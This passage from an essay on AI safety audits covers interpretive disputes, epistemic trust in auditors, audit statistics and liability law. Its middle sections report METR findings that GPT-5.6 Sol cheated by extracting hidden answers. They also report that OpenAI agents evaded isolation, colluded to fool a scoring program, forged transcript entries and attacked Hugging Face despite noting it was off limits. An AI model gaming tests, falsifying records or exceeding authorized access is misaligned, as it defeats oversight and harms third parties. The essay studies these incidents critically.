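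Legal philosophers have had a similar argument. H.L.A. Hart thought that a rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may leave toy cars in doubt, and that judges use discretion in doubtful cases. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases usually have a right answer. Courts don't need to resolve this, because an appeal court's decision ends the case either way. English courts don't treat a doctor as negligent merely because other doctors would have acted differently, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. Since 1997, they have also required that opinion to withstand logical analysis, so a doctor can't defend illogical treatment just by showing that colleagues support it.

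Ahmad and Fazal write about chatbots and fatwas, not safety audits, so applying ijtihād to audits is only a comparison. The comparison suggests that an auditor should separate clear breaches from contestable ones. A large developer in Illinois that publishes no framework has broken the law on any reading, but whether a developer broke its promise of a "prompt" review by taking nine days depends on what "prompt" means. A report that gives both findings equal weight hides this difference. Ahmad similarly criticizes chatbots for giving one fluent answer where jurists hold several.

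An audit also resembles a fatwā in its limited authority. Fazal describes a fatwā as an opinion that the person who asked for it may accept or reject, and cites the jurist al-Qarāfī, who compared the muftī to a translator of someone else's words. An auditor interprets a rule that others wrote, and a regulator or court can reach its own conclusion. Good interpreters also change their minds openly. Fazal recounts that a South Asian muftī first ruled that using a loudspeaker invalidated prayer, then allowed but discouraged it, and explained why he had changed his ruling.

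The comparison is limited because jurists can't amend the Qur'an, whereas a legislature can rewrite an unclear rule about AI. If auditors keep disagreeing about what "substantially complied" means, lawmakers can define it, and they shouldn't keep a careless phrase just because disagreement is respectable.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Testers also have to interpret, because someone must decide what counts as passing. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person rather than how long the model can keep running.

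METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

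There is a case for each choice. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success makes some sense if the worry is what an agent could achieve by any means, though most real jobs have no hidden answer. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, even though this choice looks neutral.

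METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. That conclusion was sensible, but METR reached it by judgement rather than directly from a test result.

Writing the scoring rule before the test, as METR did, prevents testers from picking whichever number they like. But the rule may still not suit a model that cheats unusually often, so METR was right to publish all three estimates. METR also warned that the wording of its instructions could affect how much a model cheats.

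METR drew some reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect open cheating and concealment, it would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. It had already noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. On this view, auditors need evidence beyond test results, such as records of what models do inside the company, to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour. METR's reassurance looked weaker two weeks later, when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were among those that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had not prevented a serious incident, although investigators could later read much of the agents' reasoning.

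### What happened at Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face break-in began during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents software flaws to exploit, but many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message each other. They worked together to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort.

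METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs these events from records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. An internal model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model, so the investigators couldn't run new experiments on it. They worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

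The counts are the strongest part of the investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It traced a random sample of 100 messages to check for missing records, and concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the figure of 700 depends on how joining was defined, and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

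The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way, so some of them worked out how to make a transcript show a result that hadn't occurred. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All those it found were small, obvious experiments, but METR can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

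METR's claim about motive is less secure. It says the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. The evidence is a set of tags that AI analysts gave to 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work, so most had both tags. Asked for each agent's main motive, the analysts chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the tags carefully. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its choice.

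The AI analysts were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used them because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days. The analysts made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, an analyst didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied but isn't confident it would have noticed.

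METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run the model. OpenAI supplied the records, the analysts and the computing time for an investigation of its own agents. The conclusions may still be right, and the work would have been impossible without OpenAI's help. But it would be worth having another team analyse the same transcripts with a different company's model, starting with the question of motive.

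Some findings about the agents' intentions have more direct support. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that Hugging Face's systems were off limits. METR often found similar remarks in the samples it checked, and its search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. The transcripts show that agents wrote such things and carried on, but whether they "knew" they were doing wrong, in the sense that matters for blame, depends on what the word means for a machine.

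METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not establish whether the company took reasonable care.

### Who should settle which question?

Auditors can avoid some confusion by separating their questions before they start. The table shows these questions separately for examples from the network claim, METR's test and the Hugging Face investigation.

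| Question | Kind | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the filter stop these 300 attacks? | Empirical | Testers, with another team repeating some of the work |
| Is the model on sale the one the auditor tested? | Empirical | Auditors with access to the developer's records |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Empirical, but partly inferred from their words | Investigators, with another team reading the same records |
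| Did the model cheat or find a fair shortcut? | Interpretive | Testers, under a rule they publish beforehand |
| Has the developer substantially complied? | Interpretive | Auditors who give reasons, subject to a regulator or court |
| Is a failure rate of up to 1% acceptable? | A choice about risk | Legislators, or a public body that answers to them |

Testing can't show whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable. People may well accept it if a failure means a clumsy translation, but not if it means a working attack on a hospital. An auditor won't find the answer in the standard either, unless someone has already written it there. In Illinois, the developer will largely make that choice. The hospital's patients, who would suffer from a bad choice, have no say unless a public authority sets limits on their behalf.

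That authority would also have to decide how much assurance to demand. A moderate audit costs more and takes longer than a limited one, which may delay a useful product. Testers can estimate the cost and auditors can describe what a cheaper audit would miss, but neither has a special right to decide whether the extra confidence is worth the money.

Choosing the acceptable risk before testing begins would help, because that limit determines how much testing an auditor needs. An auditor would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 uses, and about three billion to support a limit of one in a billion, which might be reasonable if a single failure could kill thousands of people. Nobody could run that many realistic attacks on a hospital network, so the developer would have to show by other means that a failure could not do so much damage,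 for example by limiting what the model can reach.

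## May people who cannot check an audit rely on it?

Suppose an auditor completes its 30,000 trials, finds no failures and publishes a favourable report on the network claim. The hospital's head of security can read the report, but she can't repeat the trials and has no good way to tell whether the auditor chose the right attacks. She still has to decide how much to trust it, because that affects how much the hospital spends to protect its network. Her patients know less than she does and depend on her decision.

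### Believing what one can't check

Philosophers call her position epistemic dependence. She has to rely on someone else's knowledge because getting the evidence herself would take time, training or talent that she lacks. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that relying on an expert in this way can be rational. If an expert has good evidence for a claim, and a layperson has good reasons to think the expert does, then the layperson has a good reason to believe the claim, even if she could never follow the evidence. Hardwig himself believed in relativity, although he had struggled with freshman calculus and couldn't read the books that support it. He observed that if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society discovered more.

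Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. An AI audit that combines security tests, staff interviews and a study of the model's inner workings will probably have authors in the same position.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson who recognizes somebody as an expert should usually defer, and should let the expert judge any objections she raises. But she may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Bias matters more to laypeople than to fellow experts because laypeople can't test the expert's arguments for themselves.

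It is hard to accept his view that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert aren't evidence for the expert's claim. He argues that the case for the claim is no stronger after she learns that the expert has evidence. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, while agreeing that experts depend on each other. Almassi's objection seems right for audits. If an auditor is more likely to pass a safe model than an unsafe one, its verdict is evidence about whether a model is safe, even for a reader who has never seen a test.

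Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, raises a more serious objection. Hardwig later called this kind of trust "blind", which Goldman takes to imply that a layperson can't have rational grounds for trusting an expert. He imagines someone in a parked car, eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the stranger, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the stranger is blindfolded. Similarly, the head of security can't judge an attack, but she can find out whether the auditor had access to the model without its filter. Hardwig's exceptions already assume that laypeople can discover things like this, so he and Goldman disagree less than the word "blind" suggests.

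### What can a layperson check?

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He suggests five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. how other experts rate them, including through formal credentials
4. signs of interests or biases
5. their past record of being right.

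A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but she may notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. Goldman thinks the best source of evidence may be an expert's past record, which a novice can sometimes check. For example, only an expert can predict an eclipse more than a century ahead, but anyone in the right town on the day can see whether the prediction was correct.

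Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wanted tests that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web could apply. She suggests asking whether a speaker has relevant expertise, communicates honestly and is accountable to other experts, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree. Her warning signs include conflicts of interest, selective use of data, refusal to reveal methods, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. For example, if a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from land animals to whales, and an opponent of evolution simply repeats that no transitional fossils exist, a listener can tell that the opponent hasn't answered.

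The table applies these tests to METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The first five tests are Goldman's and the other four are Anderson's.

| Test | What a user would find | Could an ordinary user do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning | Partly; she can see whether they answer each other, but not who is right |
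| Agreement | Anthropic had also reviewed the report internally, which isn't independent support | Rarely; she would need to know how each reviewer reached its view |
| Ratings and credentials | No American state had yet set up a way to designate AI auditors | Yes, but she would learn little |
| Interests | METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see future models | Yes |
| Past record | Events have clearly tested few of METR's conclusions | Only after public incidents |
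| Expertise | METR has published its earlier evaluations | Yes, roughly |
| Honesty | METR admitted that a developer could have gamed its methods | Yes, for obvious signs |
| Answering to other experts | METR published its checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers | Partly |
| Consensus | Few outsiders had seen the confidential evidence | No |

In an afternoon, an ordinary user could check an auditor's interests and rough level of expertise and look for obvious dishonesty. Those checks may expose an untrustworthy auditor, but they give little evidence that a trustworthy one was right about a particular model.

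Anderson's tests work better for her own example, climate change, than for AI audits. She cites a survey of scientific papers in which 75% accepted or assumed that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed. Thousands of scientists had worked on that question, but only a few teams may see the evidence on a frontier model. Anderson also ranks expertise partly by doctorates, journal articles and prizes, which are a poor guide to who is good at getting past a filter.

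Many users will probably ask a chatbot whether to believe an audit. Ahmad warns that users of religious chatbots may find an invented answer as authoritative as a well-established one, and the same could happen with answers about audits. If the chatbot runs on the audited model, the user is also relying on the developer again.

Even people who could apply the tests may not do so. Anderson thinks Americans can judge experts but often don't, partly because they get their news from irresponsible media and mix mainly with people who share their politics. They also tend to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. A hospital association could apply the tests for its members, who would then need to assess only the association.

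Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus, and Hardwig gives similar advice for cases where experts are divided. But the hospital can't wait for long, because it must either spend money on protecting its network or leave the network as it is.

### Taqlīd

Muslim jurists have rules for people who must act before they can know. In *taqlīd*, a person relies on a qualified jurist's ruling without checking its proof. The jurist's own reasoning is called *ijtihād*. Sunni writers often use "taqlīd" critically, to mean conformity without justification, but Shia writers use it for the ordinary and proper practice of laypeople. Medieval philosophers in the Islamic world had a lively debate about how far people should think for themselves, according to *Al-Ghazali on Taqlid, Ijtihad, and Forming Beliefs*.

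Twelver Shiism, the largest branch of Shia Islam, has particularly explicit rules on this. In *Islamic Laws*, his manual for followers, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani gives believers three options in religious law. They can become qualified jurists, follow one, or take precautions, which means acting in a way that is certain to fulfil the duty. Anyone who can't become a jurist or take precautions must follow a jurist. Believers don't need a jurist for duties beyond dispute, such as prayer, and they may not accept the fundamentals of the faith merely on someone's word.

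Followers have to check the jurist, but not the proof behind his ruling. Sistani requires him to be a living adult man of good character, among other things, and treats the opinion of trustworthy neighbours as a sign of that character. If followers know that jurists disagree on questions they commonly face, they must follow the most learned one. They can identify him through their own scholarship or through two upright experts, as long as two others don't contradict them. One expert they trust is also enough, as is any other rational basis for confidence, such as statements from a group of scholars. They must also be confident that the jurist's manual gives his rulings correctly, but they needn't investigate merely because he might have changed his mind.

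This duty developed over time. In the thirteenth century, al-Muḥaqqiq al-Ḥillī required people to look for the best jurist in their own area, according to WikiShia. Al-ʿAllāma al-Ḥillī later dropped this geographical limit and ranked learning above piety. People selecting an auditor may likewise have to choose between skill and independence if the most skilled team also has the closest ties to the developer.

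If nobody can tell which jurist is most learned, Sistani tells followers to prefer the one who researches more carefully and is more cautious in his rulings. If they can't distinguish the jurists that way either, they may generally follow either one. In some cases, though, they must satisfy both rulings. For example, if two equally qualified jurists disagree about whether someone should say the full form of a prayer or the short form meant for travellers, that person says both.

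If one auditor finds that a model can break into networks and another disagrees, the hospital can take precautions as if the first is right, perhaps by disconnecting patient monitors from the internet. This costs money, but the head of security doesn't have to decide which auditor is better. Patients can't take such precautions themselves, since they can't change the hospital's network.

Followers of jurists and readers of audits both need other experts to help them judge a person whose reasoning they can't assess. Following a jurist needn't be passive. *Religious Authority beyond Domination and Discipline*, an ethnography of a Twelver Shia community in Britain, describes laypeople who use clerical authority as expert opinion, and argues that this use is inseparable from their own agency.

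Al-Ghazālī compared people choosing between jurists to the parent of a sick child. The parent is at fault for treating the child without consulting a doctor, or for consulting two doctors and ignoring the better one. Iqra Online's *Taqlid* describes critics who object that a doctor charges a fee but has no other claim on a patient's wealth, whereas jurists are involved in their followers' financial obligations. Critics also say that doctors welcome questions and jurists don't. An auditor has no claim on the hospital's money, but it doesn't have to answer the hospital's questions, because its contract is with the developer.

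The parallel with following a jurist fails because events can show that an auditor was wrong. If a model passes an audit and then breaks into a hospital's network, anyone can see that something went wrong, even without expertise. A traveller who says the wrong form of a prayer sees no comparable evidence of the mistake. The public therefore has a check on auditors that a jurist's followers lack, although it comes too late for the first victim. Good faith also counts for less with audits. Sistani accepts some defective acts of worship as valid if the person had a good excuse for not knowing better, but a hospital that had good reason to trust an audit is still harmed by the attack.

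Believers also choose their own jurist, whereas the developer usually chooses the auditor. A jurist's authority can continue after his death if he was more learned than the living jurists, but an audit may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

Relying on an authority doesn't excuse people from acting on what they know themselves. Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars?* (2026) begins with an eloquent believer who takes a dispute with a neighbour to a trusted judge. In a well-known saying, the Prophet warned that someone who argues better and so wins what rightfully belongs to another takes away a piece of fire. By the same reasoning, developers who know of a flaw that the auditor missed can't treat a favourable report as permission to release the model. A head of security who has seen the model carry out an attack shouldn't ignore it just because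 an auditor found none.

### How much does a second audit add?

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that an audit passes 30% of the unsafe ones and 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the audit passes 30 of the 100 unsafe ones and 810 of the 900 safe ones, so 30 of the 840 systems that pass are unsafe. A reader who learns that a system passed can therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 10% to about 3.6%.

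If a second auditor has the same error rates and works independently, it passes nine of the 30 unsafe systems and 729 of the 810 safe ones, so the chance that a system with two passes is unsafe falls to 1.2%. But if the second auditor repeats the first one's verdict, it passes all 840 and the chance stays at 3.6%.

| Second auditor | Unsafe systems still passing | Safe systems still passing | Chance that a passing system is unsafe |
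|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Works independently | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
| Copies the first auditor half the time | 19.5 | 769.5 | 2.5% |
| Always copies the first auditor | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |

The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before any audit, the odds that a system is safe are 9 to 1. A safe system is three times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so one pass raises the odds to 27 to 1, and a second independent pass raises them to 81 to 1. An auditor who copies the first is equally likely to agree whether or not the system is safe, so a second pass from that auditor leaves the odds at 27 to 1.

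Goldman proves this result for experts in general. If X has already endorsed a claim, Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y agrees | X agrees and the claim is true) > P(Y agrees | X agrees and the claim is false).

A guru's devoted followers fail this condition, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. An expert Y who follows X only 40% of the time also fails it if that figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. But Y could meet the condition by reading X's reasons, looking for objections X missed and agreeing only after answering them. An auditor who treats an earlier report this way can add evidence.

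Two auditors who have no contact may still run the same tests and rely on logs that the developer selected, so neither will see what the developer left out. Shared funding can also push them towards the same favourable conclusion. Goldman cites a comparison in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies did. Some of that difference may be because companies pay to study their more promising drugs. Still, readers should give a second favourable report much less weight if the same company paid for both.

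A reader also needs to know what share of systems are unsafe. If half were unsafe, the same audit would leave a 25% chance that a passing system was unsafe. An auditor can't provide the share of unsafe systems just by describing its tests, and nobody knows it for frontier AI.

A pass is even weaker evidence of safety when the developer chooses which audits to publish. Suppose a developer hires three independent auditors and publishes a passing report if at least one of them passes the system. With the original numbers, about 66 of the 100 unsafe systems and 899 of the 900 safe ones would get a published pass, so a system with a published pass would have a 6.8% chance of being unsafe. Readers therefore need to know about the audits that the developer didn't publish.

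### What does a clean audit certify?

Even an accurate audit can mislead people who misunderstand its conclusion. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. A clean opinion from a financial auditor gives "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Many readers take it to mean that the company is sound.

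KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later. American auditors must say if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive another year, so it was reasonable for the public to expect some warning. But a clean opinion is not a guarantee that a bank will survive a sudden rush of withdrawals.

In a New Zealand study published in 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to standards that didn't require what the public could reasonably expect, and 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards. Clearer explanations to the public would therefore have closed only about a third of the gap.

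AI audits could produce all three parts. A patient who thinks a pass rules out any future attack expects too much. A patient who thinks an audit under the Illinois law limits how dangerous a model may be has a reasonable expectation that the law doesn't meet. An auditor who reports tests it never ran has failed by any standard. Better wording would help in the first case, but the second needs a stronger law and the third needs inspections.

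### Comfort or knowledge?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, sees a more basic problem than misunderstanding. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he called auditing a ritual of verification and argued that it often produces comfort instead of knowledge. Auditors increasingly check an organization's control systems rather than the work those systems are supposed to control. The organization then learns to produce whatever records auditors want, which can distract its staff from the work. Certificates for AI management, such as Anthropic's, are open to this criticism.

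Some audits do produce knowledge, though, and people are right to take comfort from those. Gujarat's old pollution audits fit Power's description well, but audits there became much more accurate once researchers took over choosing, paying and checking the auditors. So auditing doesn't have to be an empty ritual. Power's criticism is still a good reason to doubt audits that examine only procedures. A reader could ask whether the auditor ran any check that could have produced a bad result, and whether it has ever published a bad result.

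The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and refuse to trust those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. To do this, they need evidence they can use to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable. Publishing everything may not help, because few people can find the important page in a thousand. She also values arrangements that make the trusted party vulnerable, such as a shop's promise to refund customers who change their minds. An auditor could do something similar by promising to correct its reports publicly.

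On O'Neill's view, an audit that makes people trust a dangerous system does harm, even if it succeeds as public relations. Most research on trust in AI doesn't test for this. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems. This figure measures general trust in AI, but it doesn't show whether an audit would or should change people's minds.

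*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested labels more directly, through interviews with 12 people and a survey of another 302. The labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But people may not act as they say they would in a survey, and the result doesn't show whether they can tell a good certificate from a poor one. A more useful experiment would show some people a thorough audit and others a superficial one, and see whether only the thorough audit increased their trust. If both increased trust equally, labels could help weak auditors as much as strong ones.

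### When is it reasonable to rely on an audit?

Relying on an audit seems reasonable if the reader, or someone she has good reason to trust, can find out:

- which claim and which version of the model the auditor examined, and what it left out
- when it did the work, and whether the developer has changed the model or its safeguards since
- what access it had, and what it requested but didn't get
- who chose it, who paid for the work and what it could lose by reporting bad news
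- how often its earlier conclusions have turned out to be wrong
- how somebody who finds a mistake can report it and get an answer.

An auditor that publishes its terms of work can supply the first four, although the developer has to announce later changes to the model. A record of error is much harder to obtain because serious failures are rare. If 10% of systems are unsafe, an auditor that passes every system without testing any still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row that are all safe. A short record without known failures is therefore weak evidence of skill. Tests with planted weaknesses would reveal an auditor's mistakes sooner, without harming anyone.

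Outsiders need a way to contest findings because they may notice what the auditor missed. If a security researcher gets past the filter a day after the report comes out, she should be able to send the attack to the auditor. The auditor should then try to reproduce it and correct the report if it works. California's planned registry will take complaints about auditors' misconduct, which doesn't include honest mistakes. Whether people who relied on a bad audit have a right to compensation is a separate legal question.

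Developers need a way to contest findings too. With the original numbers, audits fail 70 unsafe systems and 90 safe ones, so more than half of the failed systems are safe. A developer should be able to ask for a second examination by another independent auditor, as long as both results are public.

The more a reader could lose, the more of these conditions she should insist on. A student choosing a chatbot to help with an essay can reasonably accept a recent audit without knowing the auditor's record. The hospital's head of security should ask for more, and should keep the patient monitors off the internet even if the audit meets every condition, because in the example two independent passes still left a 1.2% chance that the system was unsafe.

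## If an audited system causes harm, who answers for it?

Suppose the hospital trusts the favourable report and leaves its patient monitors online. An attacker uses the audited model to shut down the network, an alarm fails to sound, and a patient suffers brain damage. Having hired a qualified auditor who found nothing wrong won't usually excuse the developer, because delegating verification doesn't by itself transfer responsibility for the result. But an audit can affect what the patient has to prove and whom she can sue.

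### Duties that can't be handed over

Normally, a company that hires an independent contractor isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. If a shop hires a plumber who floods the flat next door, the neighbour usually has to sue the plumber. A party with a *non-delegable duty* is an exception. It may pay someone else to do the work, but remains liable if that person does it carelessly.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule to car brakes in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968). A driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect a problem. The court held her liable anyway, because she couldn't pass on her duty to keep the brakes working by hiring a garage. The court relied partly on a broader rule for activities that threaten death or serious injury unless somebody maintains the equipment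 carefully.

The UK Supreme Court reasoned differently in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old had suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. It held that the education authority would be liable if the contractors had been negligent, because the authority had taken charge of a vulnerable child and delegated part of its own job to them. The hospital patient likewise has no control over how the developer chooses its contractors, but the developer never took charge of her. *Maloney* therefore seems the better precedent for frontier AI, though a court might not extend a rule about brakes to testing a model.

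Even under *Maloney*, liability requires that somebody was careless. If the developer and auditor both worked carefully and still missed the flaw, the patient needs another basis for her claim. She might argue that the model was a defective product, for which a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

Legal liability does not always imply moral blame. It would be harsh to blame the driver in *Maloney*, who did what a sensible owner does. People who delegate an important task deserve blame if they choose a bad delegate, withhold what the delegate needs or fail to supervise. Civil lawyers call fault in choosing *culpa in eligendo* and fault in supervising *culpa in vigilando*. A developer is at fault in these ways if it looks for a lenient auditor, refuses the auditor access to the model without its filter, or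 doesn't read the report. The same duties apply to a state that lets others verify on its behalf, as the FAA did with Boeing.

A developer that chose, equipped and supervised its auditor well isn't to blame for the auditor's mistake. But it may still owe compensation to a patient harmed by the system, because it created the danger and she had no part in creating it.

### How SB 813 changed course

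California considered giving developers much more protection than this. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private bodies, designated by the attorney general, certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage would have had an *affirmative defence* if the AI was certified when the injury occurred. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

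Supporters saw the shield as an incentive to seek certification, which was voluntary. Sen. McNerney's office offered "certain legal protections" to developers that obtained it. The certifying body would have had to check that a developer exercised "heightened care", so the public would have given up some lawsuits in return for more caution beforehand. A reasonable argument for this trade is that an audit costs money and may produce evidence that claimants can use, so without some protection a developer's lawyers may advise against having one.

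Fathom, which sponsored the bill, continued to describe it as aligning "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), set out the case against shielding certified AI from negligence suits. It gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still puts the cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The only penalty in the bill would have been the certifier's loss of its designation. Companies using certified AI would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, because their misconduct couldn't be intentional if they didn't know about them.

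The committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive to seek certification. It also expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Factories in Gujarat preferred lenient auditors even though a clean report gave them no immunity from lawsuits. A certificate that granted immunity would presumably have made lenient auditors more valuable to them.

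Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, objected that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because a standard was poor. A coalition of advocacy groups added that a developer would have stayed protected even while the attorney general was acting against its certifier.

The protection shrank as the bill advanced.

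| Version | Effect in a civil case |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| January 2026 | No liability protection among the bill's listed provisions |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

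The presumption had already narrowed the bill's liability protection considerably, because it covered only developers and a claimant could challenge it with evidence. By January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses no longer listed any liability protection among the bill's provisions, and it quoted TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The next change came in July, when McNerney agreed to an amendment about audits as evidence, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

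Under the enacted text, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. Both the developer and the patient could use this provision, because it applies whatever the audit found. The patient could, for example, point to an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored. An audit of biological risks would presumably carry little weight in a case about a network attack.

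The law also says that nobody is liable "solely" for failing to comply with one of its standards, so a developer isn't liable merely for never hiring an IVO. If Consumer Attorneys was right about what courts could already do, the clause on audits adds little to existing law. The clause is still better than immunity because it lets a court ask how good the audit was.

### Suing an auditor someone else hired

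The patient might also sue the auditor, but she has no contract with it. Courts have been wary of such claims for almost a century, mainly in cases about financial loss.

In 1924, the accounting firm Touche Niven approved the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer whose managers had recorded customer debts that did not exist. Touche knew that Stern would use the accounts to borrow, and supplied 32 copies. Ultramares Corporation lent Stern money after seeing one of them, and Stern went bankrupt the following year.

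New York's highest court ruled in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) that the lender couldn't sue the accountants for ordinary negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, because a jury might find the audit so poor as to show that the accountants had no genuine belief in their own report.

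The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had taken over an electronics company and said it had relied on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had made a loss. The judges held that an auditor could owe such a claimant a duty of care only if the harm was foreseeable, the parties had a sufficiently close relationship, and it was fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Caparo lost because the law requires company audits to help shareholders supervise managers, not to help investors decide what to buy.

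California takes a similar approach. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), its Supreme Court held that only an auditor's client can sue for ordinary negligence in an audit, although people whom the auditor specifically intended to influence can sue over a negligent misstatement. The court noted that the client controls most of the information and that investors can protect themselves by doing their own research.

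These reasons apply to some of the losses an AI audit could cause. If the auditor earned $500,000 and ten hospitals each lost $20 million in business, their combined claims would be 400 times its fee. But the cases concern people who lost money after relying on accounts. The patient suffered a physical injury, probably never read the report, and had no way to check the model herself.

Courts are more willing to protect people from physical harm. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. Many American courts accept a related rule. A person who carelessly performs a safety service for someone else can be liable to an injured stranger if the carelessness increased the danger, if the person had taken over a duty owed to the stranger, or if someone's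 reliance on the service led to the injury.

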